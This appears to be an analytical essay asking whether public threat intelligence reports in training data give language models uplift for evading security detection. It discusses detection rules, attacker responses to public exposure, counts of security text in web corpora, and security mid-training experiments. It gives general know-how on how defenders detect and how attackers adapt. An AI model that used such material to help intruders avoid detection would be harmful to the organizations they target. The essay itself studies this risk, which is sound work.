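# Public threat intelligence reports as AI training data: do they teach models to evade detection?

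## What is in a public threat report, and how could a model learn evasion from it?

A threat intelligence report is a published account of an attacker, an attack campaign or a piece of malware (malicious software), written mainly for defenders, the people who protect an organization's computers. Security companies, government agencies and independent researchers publish these reports, many of them free on the web, so they can end up in the web text used to train large language models. A typical report explains how intruders worked and how defenders can spot them, and an attacker could use the second part to avoid detection. Whether a model learns to use the reports this way, and how much it matters if it does, depends on what they contain and how their content could reach an attacker.

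### The parts of a report

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes threat intelligence reports as generally prose documents about attackers, their methods and their targets. In practice, the reports contain much besides prose. A representative example is *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a 42-page analysis by two US agencies, CISA and NSA, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. It covers a backdoor, a program that gives intruders lasting access to a machine. The report opens with a narrative of who the agencies think the intruders were, what kinds of organization they hit, and how long they stayed inside one victim's network (from April 2024 until at least September 2025). It then gives identifying details of the malware samples, about twelve pages on what the malware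 does, and about nine on how to detect it. Advice on response and prevention follows, and an appendix matches the intruders' behavior to a standard catalog.

The identifying details are indicators of compromise, which are concrete traces of an attack. Johnson and colleagues give examples including a server's internet address, a domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, and a file hash, which is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Publishers often also supply indicators as a machine-readable list that security software can load directly. Each indicator points to a single file, server or message, so it is a poor guide to the next attack. An attacker's tradecraft, or way of working, lasts longer than the particular files or addresses used. It consists of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).

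The standard catalog of attackers' methods is ATT&CK, which the US nonprofit MITRE started in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tactic is the "why" of an action, a technique is the "how", and a procedure is the specific way an attacker carried it out. For example, the goal of getting other people's passwords is a tactic, a general method of getting them is a technique, and what one group did at one victim is a procedure. MITRE draws the catalog mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, and analysts then use ATT&CK's terms to label the findings in new reports. A model that trains on the web may therefore meet the same behavior many times, in the original report, in the catalog and in later reports that use the catalog's wording.

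ATT&CK also pairs attacks with defenses. The October 2026 release lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems, along with 703 detection strategies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Evasion means carrying out an attack without security software or analysts noticing. ATT&CK long listed evasion under a tactic named Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

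A public threat report is a finished product. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, reviewed 123 papers on threat intelligence and surveyed 18 practitioners who produce it. They describe a largely manual job in which analysts pick the attacker's traces out of noisy logs, match the behavior to a catalog such as ATT&CK, remove anything that would identify the victim, and convert the result into the formats that recipients use. Publishers almost never release the underlying evidence. Training on reports therefore exposes a model to an analyst's selection and interpretation, and to very little of the raw record in which defenders have to find an attack. The selection can still be detailed. For their experiments, Vasan and colleagues used the text of published incident reports to rebuild five real campaigns, each with 10 to 22 steps, in a test network.

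Publishers also decide who may see a report before it becomes training data. CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security marked their report TLP:CLEAR, a label that lets anyone share it and is meant for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". A developer who later adds the report to a training corpus relies on the publishers' judgment of that risk.

### Rule collections and product research

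The detection part of a report often contains detection rules, which are written conditions that raise an alert when recorded activity matches them. Rules are written in several public formats. According to SigmaHQ, the project behind the Sigma format, Sigma is for log files, Snort is for network traffic, and YARA is for files. SigmaHQ offers a collection of more than 3,000 free rules. Some of them cover a particular campaign or piece of malware and are useful for a limited time, while others detect a behavior regardless of who the attacker is.

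Companies publish rules as well. Elastic, which sells security software, keeps its detection logic in public repositories, including rules that run on customers' machines. Commercial vendors often draw on crowdsourced rules, as Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) note in a study of the Sigma collection, so even products with secret rules can overlap with public ones. Much detection logic still stays private. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) describes organizations that combine open rules with commercial ones and with in-house rules for their own networks.

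Teuwen and colleagues also studied how people write rules. In their workshops, participants ranging from students to experienced analysts inspected samples of network traffic and wrote 3,146 valid rules for four scenarios. Many had trouble writing rules that worked beyond the test samples they could see, and prior experience made surprisingly little difference. A rule therefore contains information about the examples its author worked from as well as about the attack.

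Research on what security products record and what makes them raise an alert is related to threat reports. It is less common, but more directly relevant to evasion because it describes the defender's tools rather than an attacker's past actions.

### What endpoint software does

The equipment is mostly endpoint detection and response (EDR). An endpoint is a device on a network, such as a laptop, a phone or a server. Young (2021) defines EDR as continuous monitoring and collection of data from endpoints, together with rules-based automated response and analysis, in *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, the memorandum directing US agencies to adopt EDR.

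Detection software first records activity on a device, such as a program starting, a file changing, or the machine opening a network connection. It then compares that record with lists of known bad files and addresses, and with rules about suspicious behavior. When something matches, it alerts an analyst and, depending on the settings, may also block the activity.

One of these steps can succeed while a later one fails. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a behavior can enter the logs and trigger a detection but never reach an analyst. The guide advises researchers to measure first how much of a behavior the logs capture, and then how much of the captured part the rules detect. A published rule belongs only to the comparing step, so someone who reads it can't tell from it whether a given organization records the necessary data, has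 switched the rule on, or has people who look at the alerts.

### From what is watched to what is not

The worry about publication is older than language models. A description of what defenders watch also gives hints about what they do not watch. Elastic's *The secret is out* argues for openness by using the example of a guard who knows where the security cameras point, and so knows which areas they miss and can check them. A burglar could use the same information. The abstract of *Exposed Detection Rules*, a SoCal Linux Expo talk, notes that attackers have the same access to open rules as defenders do. Johnson and colleagues warn that an organization that shares its logs or scan results could reveal what it can detect, and that attackers may then change their targets or methods.

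The worry combines two inferences, one much stronger than the other. The first is that defenders look for a behavior the text describes, so an attacker who shows it runs a risk. A report or a rule supports that inference well. The second is that nobody is watching for a behavior the text doesn't mention, which would follow only if the text were complete. An organization may detect behaviors that no public text describes, through in-house rules, commercial rules or an attentive analyst. A full published rule set for one product covers more of what is watched at organizations that rely on that product alone. A single report on a single campaign covers a tiny part of what an organization watches and supports hardly any conclusion about the rest.

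Learning tradecraft is also different from learning evasion. A model that learns from a report to reproduce the intruders' behavior exactly has learned to do what the rules in that report detect, and what defenders are more likely to look for since its publication. To get evasion from the report, the model or its user has to use the description of what raises an alert as a guide to what to avoid. A test that shows only that a model knows a lot about past attacks doesn't show whether it can do this.

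### Three routes from a report to an attacker

In the oldest route, an attacker reads the report himself, with no model involved. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues, writing for Trend Micro, a security company that publishes such reports, treat it as common knowledge that attackers follow security blogs. They note that leaked messages from the Conti ransomware group contain several discussions of public posts. They say attackers often learn about defenders' techniques this way and adapt.

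The other two routes involve a language model, and telling them apart requires some background on how models learn. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers set most of these weights in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous corpus, repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to make the actual continuation more likely. Over many repetitions, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and skills. Some developers add mid-training, which continues this process on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as writing on computer security. Later, the developer trains the model to follow instructions. After that, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

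Context is the text that the model receives with a request: the user's question and any document that the user pasted in or a search tool fetched. The model can use this text without any change to its weights. On one route, the attacker or a search tool supplies the report as context, as in an experiment in which Flores and colleagues gave a model one of Trend Micro's own reports. On the remaining route, the context contains no report, and the model answers from what its weights retain of the reports in its training data.

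A model whose training data ended in 2025 would have learned ATT&CK's single Defense Evasion tactic, but it can work with Stealth and Defense Impairment immediately if given the current catalog as context. Vasan and colleagues count this among the advantages of language models over older tools, which need retraining when the catalog changes. Context also supplies the exact wording of a report, whereas the weights may hold only the gist, or nothing. But an attacker who relies on the weights does not need to know that a relevant report exists, and the model may combine what it learned from hundreds of reports that no one would think to paste in together.

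The routes also call for different remedies. A publisher who withholds a detail keeps it from human readers, search tools and future training corpora. Data filtering, which removes chosen material from a training corpus, affects only what ends up in the model's weights.

### Uplift

The same report can reach an attacker in several ways, so we should measure a trained model's help by its uplift. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a given aid than with the best alternative already available. In symbols, uplift = A(aid) − A(best alternative), where A is some measure of what the attacker achieves.

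An example with invented numbers shows why the alternative matters. Suppose attackers of equal skill, all with help from a language model, try to complete an intrusion exercise without any alert reaching an analyst. One report is relevant to the exercise. The table gives their successes per 100 attempts.

| | Attacker does not supply the report | Attacker supplies the report as context |
|---|---|---|
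| Model did not train on the report | 10 | 40 |
| Model trained on the report | 25 | 42 |

Supplying the report to a model that never trained on it raises the success rate from 10 to 40. Because the report is on the web, an attacker can fetch it and get this benefit without a trained model. Using a model trained on the report raises that attacker's success rate from 40 to 42, so the uplift from training is 2. The first column shows a larger uplift of 15, from 10 to 25, because it compares the two models without the report supplied.

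An evaluator who tests both models without giving them any documents would measure an uplift of 15. That figure is correct for attackers who would never have found the report. If one attacker in five is like that, the average uplift from training is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6. The uplift is also 15 for every attacker if the publisher takes the report down after the model has trained on it and no copy survives, because the best alternative then falls back to 10 while the trained model still delivers 25.

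## Did publishing detection research help attackers before language models?

Attackers read what defenders published long before they had language models, and some changed their behavior because of it. This reading is part of the "best alternative" in the uplift formula, but it is hard to say how much it helped. Attackers also lost tools and servers because of publication, and they had other ways to find out what defenders could see.

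### Attackers as readers

The best evidence comes from Conti, a ransomware group that broke into companies, encrypted their files and demanded payment. In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of the group's internal chats. Krebs (2022), a cybercrime journalist, puts Conti's staff at anywhere from 65 to more than 100 people and cites an estimate of at least $180 million in revenue for 2021.

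According to *Lessons from the Conti Leaks* (BushidoToken, 2022), one Conti member mentioned in the group's chats that he read reports on Turla, a Russian espionage group. Haas, in *Phishing Takeaways from the Conti Ransomware Leaks*, quotes an internal guide in which Conti tells new recruits to study what outsiders publish about the group, because a trick that researchers have uncovered no longer works. Conti also warns them that public sources don't reveal everything and that defenders may conceal things or deceive. Whoever wrote the guide therefore assumed that defenders look for the techniques they describe, but did not assume that they miss the ones they leave out.

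Conti did not always change its methods after reading about them in public. In April 2021 Cofense, the email security company that published Haas's analysis, described a new phishing campaign linked to the group, and another researcher posted a recording of his encounter with it on YouTube. A member passed the coverage to his boss and predicted that it wouldn't affect the work much. Later that year Conti used the same approach to deploy its ransomware. Public research on a method hurts an attacker only if its next targets have defended against it, and Conti bet that many had not.

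Intelligence agencies also read published reports. In February 2015, the security company Kaspersky Lab described the Equation Group, which researchers have linked to the US National Security Agency. According to SecurityWeek's *"Vault 7" Leak Shows CIA Learned From NSA Mistakes*, CIA staff began a discussion a few days later titled "What did Equation do wrong, and how can we avoid doing the same?", which WikiLeaks later published. The CIA could learn from the report without losing anything, because the exposed tools were not its own.

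### What exposure cost the exposed

The group that a report exposes is in a different position. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a long report on APT1, a Chinese military espionage unit. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that stays in its victims' networks for a long time.) The report included more than 3,000 indicators of compromise. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by graduate students, reconstructs the group's response. A day after publication, APT1 changed the registration details of five internet domains, four of which Mandiant had listed. The group had to replace tools and abandon servers. Mandiant saw it resume activity after about five weeks, but its activity took 153 days to return to normal. Yet more than a year after the report, another company found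 the group still using domains that researchers had already exposed.

The Columbia students studied eight groups. They left out disclosures that contained only file hashes, server addresses or domain names, because attackers can replace these easily and with little disruption. More cases come from *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025), which covers a Russian espionage group that Google tracks, and *APT reports and OPSEC evolution* (Evron and Raz, 2016), which is critical of public reporting.

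| Group | What became public | What the group did next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT10 (China) | Company report, 2013 | Stopped for several months and retooled | Columbia SIPA |
| APT10 | Company reports, 2015 and 2016 | Carried on with little change | Columbia SIPA |
| APT10 | Report coordinated with affected service providers, 2017 | Stopped for eight to ten weeks | Columbia SIPA |
| APT34 (Iran) | Large leak that tied members to their online identities | Stopped for eight to ten weeks | Columbia SIPA |
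| The Mask | Blog post | Shut down within four hours | Evron and Raz |
| COLDRIVER (Russia) | Report on one malware family, May 2025 | Used new malware five days later | Shields |

Shields gives reasons to think that exposure disrupted COLDRIVER more than the five-day gap suggests. He could not tell how long the group had been working on the new malware before the report appeared. He considers the first replacement backdoor a hasty stopgap. It was awkward to use, and Google saw it only twice in two weeks before the group dropped it for a better one. When COLDRIVER later simplified another part of its malware, it also became easier for Google to follow. Google has not seen the exposed malware since the report.

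Exposure rarely stopped a group in the long run. Only two of the eight groups in the study, APT1 and APT10, ended, and both did so after the US Justice Department charged some of their members, so the reports alone can't explain it. The students think other Chinese groups probably absorbed their members. The two Russian groups sometimes became more active after a report, and one left taunting messages for American investigators in its malware.

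Every group that kept operating also became more capable. The students attribute this partly to the disclosures, which they say forced attackers to keep developing new tools. That may be right, but the study did not compare these groups with groups that nobody had exposed, and a group that survives for years has time to improve for other reasons. The students also relied on public information and interviews, which make it hard to tell a group that has stopped from one that nobody has noticed.

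Analysts at the defense company BAE Systems reached a similar view in 2019. In Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, one of them, Saher Naumaan, points out that exposed attackers usually continue, but that replacing servers and tools costs them something. After APT10 was exposed in 2017, it kept its campaigns more separate and became harder to map, so in that case exposure also made defenders' work harder. The analysts also believe that other groups adopted tactics they had read about, but concede that it is difficult to trace an adoption to a particular report.

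Evron and Raz go further and argue that public reports help attackers more than defenders. They compare a report to free quality assurance, since a group can learn from it which mistakes gave it away. They object mainly to what companies choose to publish. Most of the text in a typical report, they say, analyzes malware, which interests other malware researchers but does little for someone running a company's network. Reports often leave out how the intruders got in and what they were after, which would help that person more. Evron and Raz still want companies to publish reports, but faster and with more of this information. They do not say how many reports they examined, and they measure neither the attackers' gain nor the defenders'.

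### When silence was the alternative

Measuring a publication's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. One of the few cases that offer some evidence involves DarkSide, the ransomware group that later attacked the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. In December 2020 two researchers, Fabian Wosar and Michael Gillespie, noticed a flaw in the group's software that allowed victims to recover their files without paying. They quietly began looking for victims to help. On January 11, 2021 the antivirus company Bitdefender, which had found the same flaw, announced a free recovery tool. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) blames the announcement for alerting the group. DarkSide said the next day that it had fixed the flaw, according to the text of the article republished by HSToday.

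Keeping the flaw in DarkSide's ransomware secret would have kept it useful for longer, though nobody knows how much longer, and would have helped only the victims two people could find. The announcement reached everyone whose files DarkSide had already locked, but later victims lost the benefit. Bitdefender rejected ProPublica's criticism as unfair to the people who help victims, and said it would continue releasing such tools. A researcher interviewed by SC Media said that even a short-lived tool forces the gang to do more work on its software. Schneier's *Breaking the Zeppelin Ransomware Encryption Scheme* notes that a company able to recover files locked by Zeppelin, another kind of ransomware, avoided advertising for fear that the criminals would fix their mistake.

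These cases are about as strong as evidence for secrecy can be, because the defenders' advantage depended on one error that the attackers could correct immediately. Most detection is less fragile. APT1 knew on the first day what Mandiant had found, but still needed five months to recover because it had to replace much of what it used.

### Open and closed detection rules

Detection rules give attackers more direct information than reports do, and companies disagree about whether to publish them. Vendors of endpoint software have usually kept theirs secret. Elastic publishes its complete set, and its *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* explains why. Customers can see what the product covers and focus their own effort on the rest, and outside researchers can find gaps and report them. Elastic responds to the objection that attackers also benefit by arguing that they will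 get the logic anyway, whether by taking the product apart or by testing against it. The company says it therefore writes rules for behavior that attackers find hard to avoid and uses several layers of protection.

Conti's chats allow a partial test of the claim that attackers would find out anyway. Krebs reports that the group budgeted several thousand dollars a month for security and antivirus products, partly to protect its own computers and partly to see which products caught its malware. It also employed people to do this testing. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) adds that security companies did not want Conti as a customer, and that in at least one case a third party bought a product for the group and charged a large premium. Even at $9,000 a month, Conti would have spent $108,000 a year, or 0.06 percent of the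 revenue that Krebs cites, so testing malware against secret detection rules was a minor expense for the group.

Having to buy a closed product and test against it may have been a real obstacle for a poorer group, and this is the best argument for secrecy. It takes more money and time than reading a public rule. The attacker also learns less, because a test shows whether the product caught one attempt but not why. Some closed products may also have held up well under testing. TechDecisions reports that Conti's members found products from Sophos and other leading vendors too difficult to get around. However, the claim seems to come from a vendor speaking partly about its own product, and good design could explain the result as well as secrecy could.

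Secrecy makes it harder for defenders to check a detection rule, because only the vendor's staff can read it. A customer or an independent tester can run simulated attacks and count how many the product catches, which is a fair check on those attacks but a weak guide to slightly different ones. Anyone can read an open rule and check whether it is too narrow, a common fault in Teuwen and colleagues' workshops. The Sigma collection contains open rules that many organizations use with different products, so one reader's correction can help all of them.

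But attackers can also easily recognize a rule that is too narrow. Elastic's argument that openness helps defenders depends on defenders finding and fixing such rules before attackers exploit them, and on the fixed rules still working once attackers have read them. The company gives no figures for how many gaps outsiders have reported, how quickly it closed them, or how often attackers exploited them first. It also has a commercial interest in promoting openness, which sets it apart from its competitors, just as vendors of closed products have an interest in promoting secrecy. The Conti evidence shows only that keeping rules secret did not stop a well-funded group from testing against them.

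### Free attack tools

A related dispute is over publishing offensive security tools, programs that carry out parts of an attack. Security professionals write them to test defenses, with the owner's permission, and often publish the code. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) describes both sides. Critics say that free tools arm attackers and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters say that the tools educate defenders, give testers up-to-date methods and bring new people into a field that is short of them. Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, found very little evidence for either side and set out to map which groups used which tools.

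He and his colleagues made fingerprints of the code in 80 public projects and searched for them in a large database of malware, including thousands of samples already attributed to particular groups. They added 29 script-based tools from companies' published reports. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* describes how they found groups at every level of skill using the tools, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, similarly found that more than 40 percent of the attackers' control servers it detected in 2020 ran open-source tools. The true share could be lower, because a company can learn to recognize a public tool by studying its code but has to discover a private one in use.

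Public code is easy to recognize, which also helps defenders. Litvak showed how to write detection rules for the public code that attackers borrow, and Intezer used one library's code to find many samples from the North Korean group Lazarus that security products had almost entirely missed. But it is hard to tell who is using a tool that anybody can download, and Litvak thinks that is why Turla used a public tool in the first stage of its intrusions. He told The Daily Swig that he doubted the value of releasing the most complete tools, which supply nearly everything an intruder needs, but that he lacked hard data on the benefits.

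His map shows that attackers used free tools, but not what they would have done without them. Conti's experience with a paid tool offers a clue. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for testing networks, and its maker sells it only to customers it has vetted. According to Krebs, Conti spent months and $60,000 to get a valid license. About half the money paid for the license, and the other half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the group. The restriction roughly doubled the price, and many smaller groups lacked the money and time that Conti had to get around it, although Krebs notes that criminals often use stolen licenses as well.

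Attackers' own documents can also become public. Silent Push's *Consequences* warned that the Conti leak, with its training materials and advice from senior members to juniors, would be more useful to aspiring ransomware operators than to defenders. A threat report is less useful than such materials for learning to attack, because it is written to help people recognize an attack.

Attackers could all download the same code and read the same reports, but they were not equally good at using them. Litvak sorted the groups he studied into three levels. The least skilled copied public code with little understanding of how it worked and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the code, and the best groups, many of them working for governments, built it into their own tools. A group like Conti, with its own testers and a budget for security products, already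 had a strong alternative to a language model. The least skilled groups had the material but didn't understand it well, so they had more to gain from a model that could explain and adapt what they copied.

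## How much security writing do models train on, and what do they gain from it?

A model can explain public security material to an unskilled attacker more reliably if it has already learned from a lot of similar material. The developers of the leading models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't count the security writing in it. But researchers have counted such writing in public web corpora, which resemble part of that data. Others have trained models on additional security text and compared test scores before and after.

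### The supply

FineWeb is a cleaned collection of web pages that Hugging Face published for training language models. It contains about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. For Trend Micro's *PRIMUS* project, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find the security text in FineWeb. The classifier is a small model that scores each text from 0 to 1 by how much it resembles security writing. Its positive examples were security texts from known sources, such as MITRE, Wikipedia and security companies' websites, and its negative examples were ten times as many random texts from FineWeb.

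They then chose the lowest score that would count as security. They sorted the texts into bands by score, took 50 from each band and had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, judge whether each was about security. In the higher bands, more than 60 percent were. Below a score of 0.003, fewer than half were, so they put the cutoff there. A text that scored 0.003 had roughly an even chance of being about security, by GPT-4o's judgment, so the score should not be read as a probability.

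The filter selected 15.3 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of FineWeb. Much of this text is not about security, because Yu and colleagues aimed only for most of it to be relevant. They note that some general text can help, since a model trained only on security text may lose other abilities. Only 1.21 billion of those tokens, or 8 percent, scored above 0.9.

Much of the collected text was also duplicated. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each snapshot of the web but not between snapshots, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times. Removing these copies left 2.57 billion tokens. Dividing this number by 15 trillion would understate the share of security text, because the 15 trillion tokens still include duplicates. A model that uses FineWeb as published would be trained on many security pages repeatedly.

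Another classifier found almost six times as much. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, trained it mainly on forum posts and scientific papers whose tags or categories showed whether they were about security. It flagged 89.8 billion of the 17.2 trillion tokens in a somewhat larger version of FineWeb, or 0.52 percent. On a set of test articles, about 94 percent of the texts it flagged were about security, but the share could be much lower on the web, where security is a rare topic. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 web pages are about security, and that a classifier flags both but also wrongly flags 3 of the other 998. It would be wrong about only 0.3 percent of pages, but three of the five pages it flagged would not be about security.

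A third count comes from a different web corpus, Nemotron-CC-v2. *CyberSecurity-100B* (WhitzardAgent Team, 2026) reports that about 0.2 percent of documents passed the first filter, a keyword search. Although its name suggests 100 billion tokens, the dataset contains about 4.4 billion English tokens.

So in a corpus of FineWeb's usual size, 15 trillion tokens, these two classifiers would label about 15 to 78 billion tokens as security, including duplicates and mistakes. The web itself has more security text. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) built a corpus for Cisco from scratch because FineWeb includes only pages that an automatic filter recognizes as English. The filter would reject many descriptions of vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit), because they are full of code, abbreviations and sentence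 fragments. Detection rules look even less like ordinary English, so counts based on FineWeb probably miss many of them, but developers can get the rules from public code repositories.

Security makes up a similar or slightly larger share of the data in the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* that 0.2 to 1.8 percent of the prompts in eight open datasets for this stage were about security.

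### How much of it is threat reports?

These totals cover every kind of security writing, and threat reports seem to be a small part of it. In the 191 million tokens that Yu and colleagues collected from known sources, for example, vulnerability descriptions make up 51 percent and pages from security companies' websites make up 34 percent. A category named "Reports" makes up only 0.5 percent, and its 11,317 entries average about 83 tokens, so they are closer to summaries than to full reports. The full reports are more likely to be among the blogs and news, which make up 5 percent, or on the company websites, mixed with product descriptions and FAQs.

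*CyberSecurity-100B* has separate labels for threat intelligence and for detection engineering, the work of writing and testing detection rules. But about 90 percent of its documents are labeled as malware analysis or vulnerabilities. The number of threat reports is still unclear, because a report about one piece of malware could be labeled as malware analysis.

### What more security text adds

Most experiments take a general pretrained model, train it further on security text, and compare its test scores before and after. The model has already learned from any security text in its original training data, so the experiments measure only what the further training adds. That may be much less than the model has learned from security text in total.

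Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on their filtered web text and collected sources. They report that its aggregate score over seven tests rose by 15.88 percent. The individual results show that the number of questions it answered correctly did not rise by the same percentage.

| What the test asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
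| Answers to questions for a professional certification (CISSP) | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| Answers to general security questions (CyberMetric) | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Answers to general security questions (SecEval) | 49.7% | 50.1% |
| Answers to questions about threat intelligence | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| The type of weakness behind a vulnerability | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| The ATT&CK techniques in a description of an attack (score from 0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
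| A vulnerability's severity rating (average error, so lower is better) | 1.27 | 1.09 |

The aggregate is the sum of the first six scores, with percentages written as fractions, minus the error in the last row. It rose from 2.29 to 2.66. Nearly half of the increase comes from the smaller error in severity ratings and about a quarter from identifying types of weakness, so two tests about vulnerabilities account for 73 percent of it. Scores improved modestly from a low starting point on the test closest to the content of threat reports, which is finding ATT&CK techniques in a description.

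In RedSage, Suryanto and colleagues similarly started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and raised its average on nine security tests from 80.8 to 84.6 percent. They also trained a version only on selected sources, including ATT&CK, guides to offensive techniques and software manuals. Its average rose by 3.64 percentage points, and 78 percent of this gain came from two tests about vulnerabilities. A version trained only on filtered web text gained 1.85 points. Yu and colleagues found the opposite. Web text alone raised their aggregate score by 11.53 percent, while selected sources alone raised it by 2.10 percent. The two projects selected different sources, so the results don't show whether a small, careful collection is generally better than a large crawl.

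Suryanto and colleagues also wrote their own multiple-choice questions from the selected sources, including a set on offensive skills. Qwen3-8B-Base answered 88.2 percent of that set correctly before any extra training and 88.8 percent after training on the material the questions were based on. The model had apparently learned most of what these questions could measure during general pretraining.

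Kassianik and colleagues made Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B by training Llama 3.1-8B on 5.1 billion tokens, repeating texts about attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures more often than the rest. The model gained 3.9 points on threat intelligence questions and 9 points on identifying types of weakness. It gained nothing on two broader security tests, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 61.7 to 59.3 percent. These scores don't show how much the repetition contributed.

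All of these models are small, and larger general models can score higher without special training. On the nine tests that Suryanto and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 86.3 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the better of the two RedSage chat models. Extra training on security text may therefore improve a leading model less, though none of these projects could test that directly.

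### MiST, step by step

*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), from the company Dream, describes the most detailed experiment. The team used mid-training on a corpus they built from a small set of documents.

The researchers first assembled a seed corpus of 64.7 million tokens. Its 3,506 security reports make up 13 percent of the tokens, and its 156,834 vulnerability records make up 37 percent. The researchers used a language model to rate 7,916 blog posts on whether they were in English and relevant to threat intelligence, and kept 2,995. They also added ATT&CK, official guidance, Sigma rules and detections for Splunk, a commercial product that searches and monitors log data. They don't give separate token counts for the Sigma rules and Splunk detections, so the share of detection logic is unknown.

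Ovadia and colleagues next had another language model rewrite the seed documents. It paraphrased them, turned them into blog posts or textbook chapters, wrote questions and answers about them, and explained technical details such as severity scores. In one published example, an ATT&CK entry becomes a lesson on how the technique works, how attackers use it and how defenders can detect it. The same model then graded the results, and the researchers discarded those with low grades. They warn that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. This process turned 64.7 million tokens into about 936 million.

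They mid-trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on the rewritten texts and a small amount of general material. This took just over two hours for the smaller model on one machine with eight processors. They then taught both models to follow instructions, using general examples and security conversations that a model had written from the same seed corpus. Finally, they trained both models on general preferences between answers.

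The final 8B model averaged 61.7 percent on 13 security tests, 13.1 percentage points above the 48.6 percent for Alibaba's released Qwen3-8B. The 32B model gained 8.6 points, from 54.6 to 63.2 percent. Ovadia and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes for these tests, so the gains could differ for models that reason before answering.

Mid-training explains only part of the gain. Ovadia and colleagues gave a second copy of the 8B base model the same instruction training but no mid-training. It averaged 57.6 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for the copy that had both (measured before a final training stage that lowered the average slightly), so mid-training added 4.8 points. The copy without mid-training still scored 9 points higher than the released Qwen3-8B. Some of that lead may also come from security text, because security conversations made up 23 percent of the instruction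 training.

On the test of identifying ATT&CK techniques from a description, the released Qwen3-8B scored 9.4 percent. With instruction training alone it scored 44.5 percent, and with mid-training as well it scored 60.2 percent. The first gain may partly come from learning the answer format. The second is harder to explain that way, because the copies with and without mid-training had the same instruction training.

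Ovadia and colleagues tested how the form of the text affected scores. When they used only one of their four kinds of rewriting, the average was between 58.7 and 60.3 percent. Leaving out any one kind lowered the average to between 59.6 and 61.0 percent, so each contributed something. The researchers also trained a model on about 2.4 billion tokens of security text without rewriting, including the Primus data. It scored lower than MiST on nearly all tests, despite training on more than twice as much text.

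The whole MiST seed corpus would make up less than 0.001% of FineWeb, but a developer can still raise a model's scores noticeably by training it on many rewritten versions of such a collection. The rarity of threat reports on the web is therefore a weaker guide to how much a model learns from them.

### Leaked test questions

Test scores are a poor measure of learning if the model has already seen the questions. This is a particular risk in security because test writers and corpus builders use the same public records. For example, a test may ask a model to identify the type of weakness from a vulnerability description that appears in the training corpus with the answer next to it.

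Ovadia and colleagues took several precautions. Before any rewriting, they removed the vulnerability records that appear in two of the main tests, as well as code examples that overlap with a test on finding vulnerable code. They generated no multiple-choice questions, so the model could not get used to the format of most tests. They also compared all training texts with the tests and deleted any text that shared a run of 13 words with a question, an answer or the instructions. In total, they removed about 3.8 percent of the candidate texts for mid-training and instruction training.

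A search for shared runs of words misses paraphrases, as Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious limitation for MiST, whose training corpus consists largely of paraphrases. Removing records before they are paraphrased avoids the problem for tests based on those records, but not for questions that someone wrote from ATT&CK, because the ATT&CK pages remained in the seed corpus. Training on those pages is more like studying the textbook an exam is based on than seeing the exam in advance, so a good score on these questions shows that the model has learned what ATT&CK says.

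Searching for similar meanings instead of identical words can overstate leakage. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched Tülu 3, an open dataset for instruction training, for texts similar to the CyberMetric questions. The search flagged 28 percent of the questions as possibly leaked, but a language model that checked the matches confirmed only 0.6 percent. Security texts share so much vocabulary that this kind of search rates many of them as similar.

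The same audit found that a dataset from the Primus project contains exact copies of 83 percent of the questions in one threat intelligence test. Yu and colleagues included them deliberately, to teach a model to reason through security problems, and left the affected tests out when they evaluated that model. The dataset did not contribute to the 15.88 percent gain, which comes from an earlier stage of training. But another developer who trained a model on the dataset and then evaluated it on those tests would get inflated scores.

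### Security knowledge and evasion

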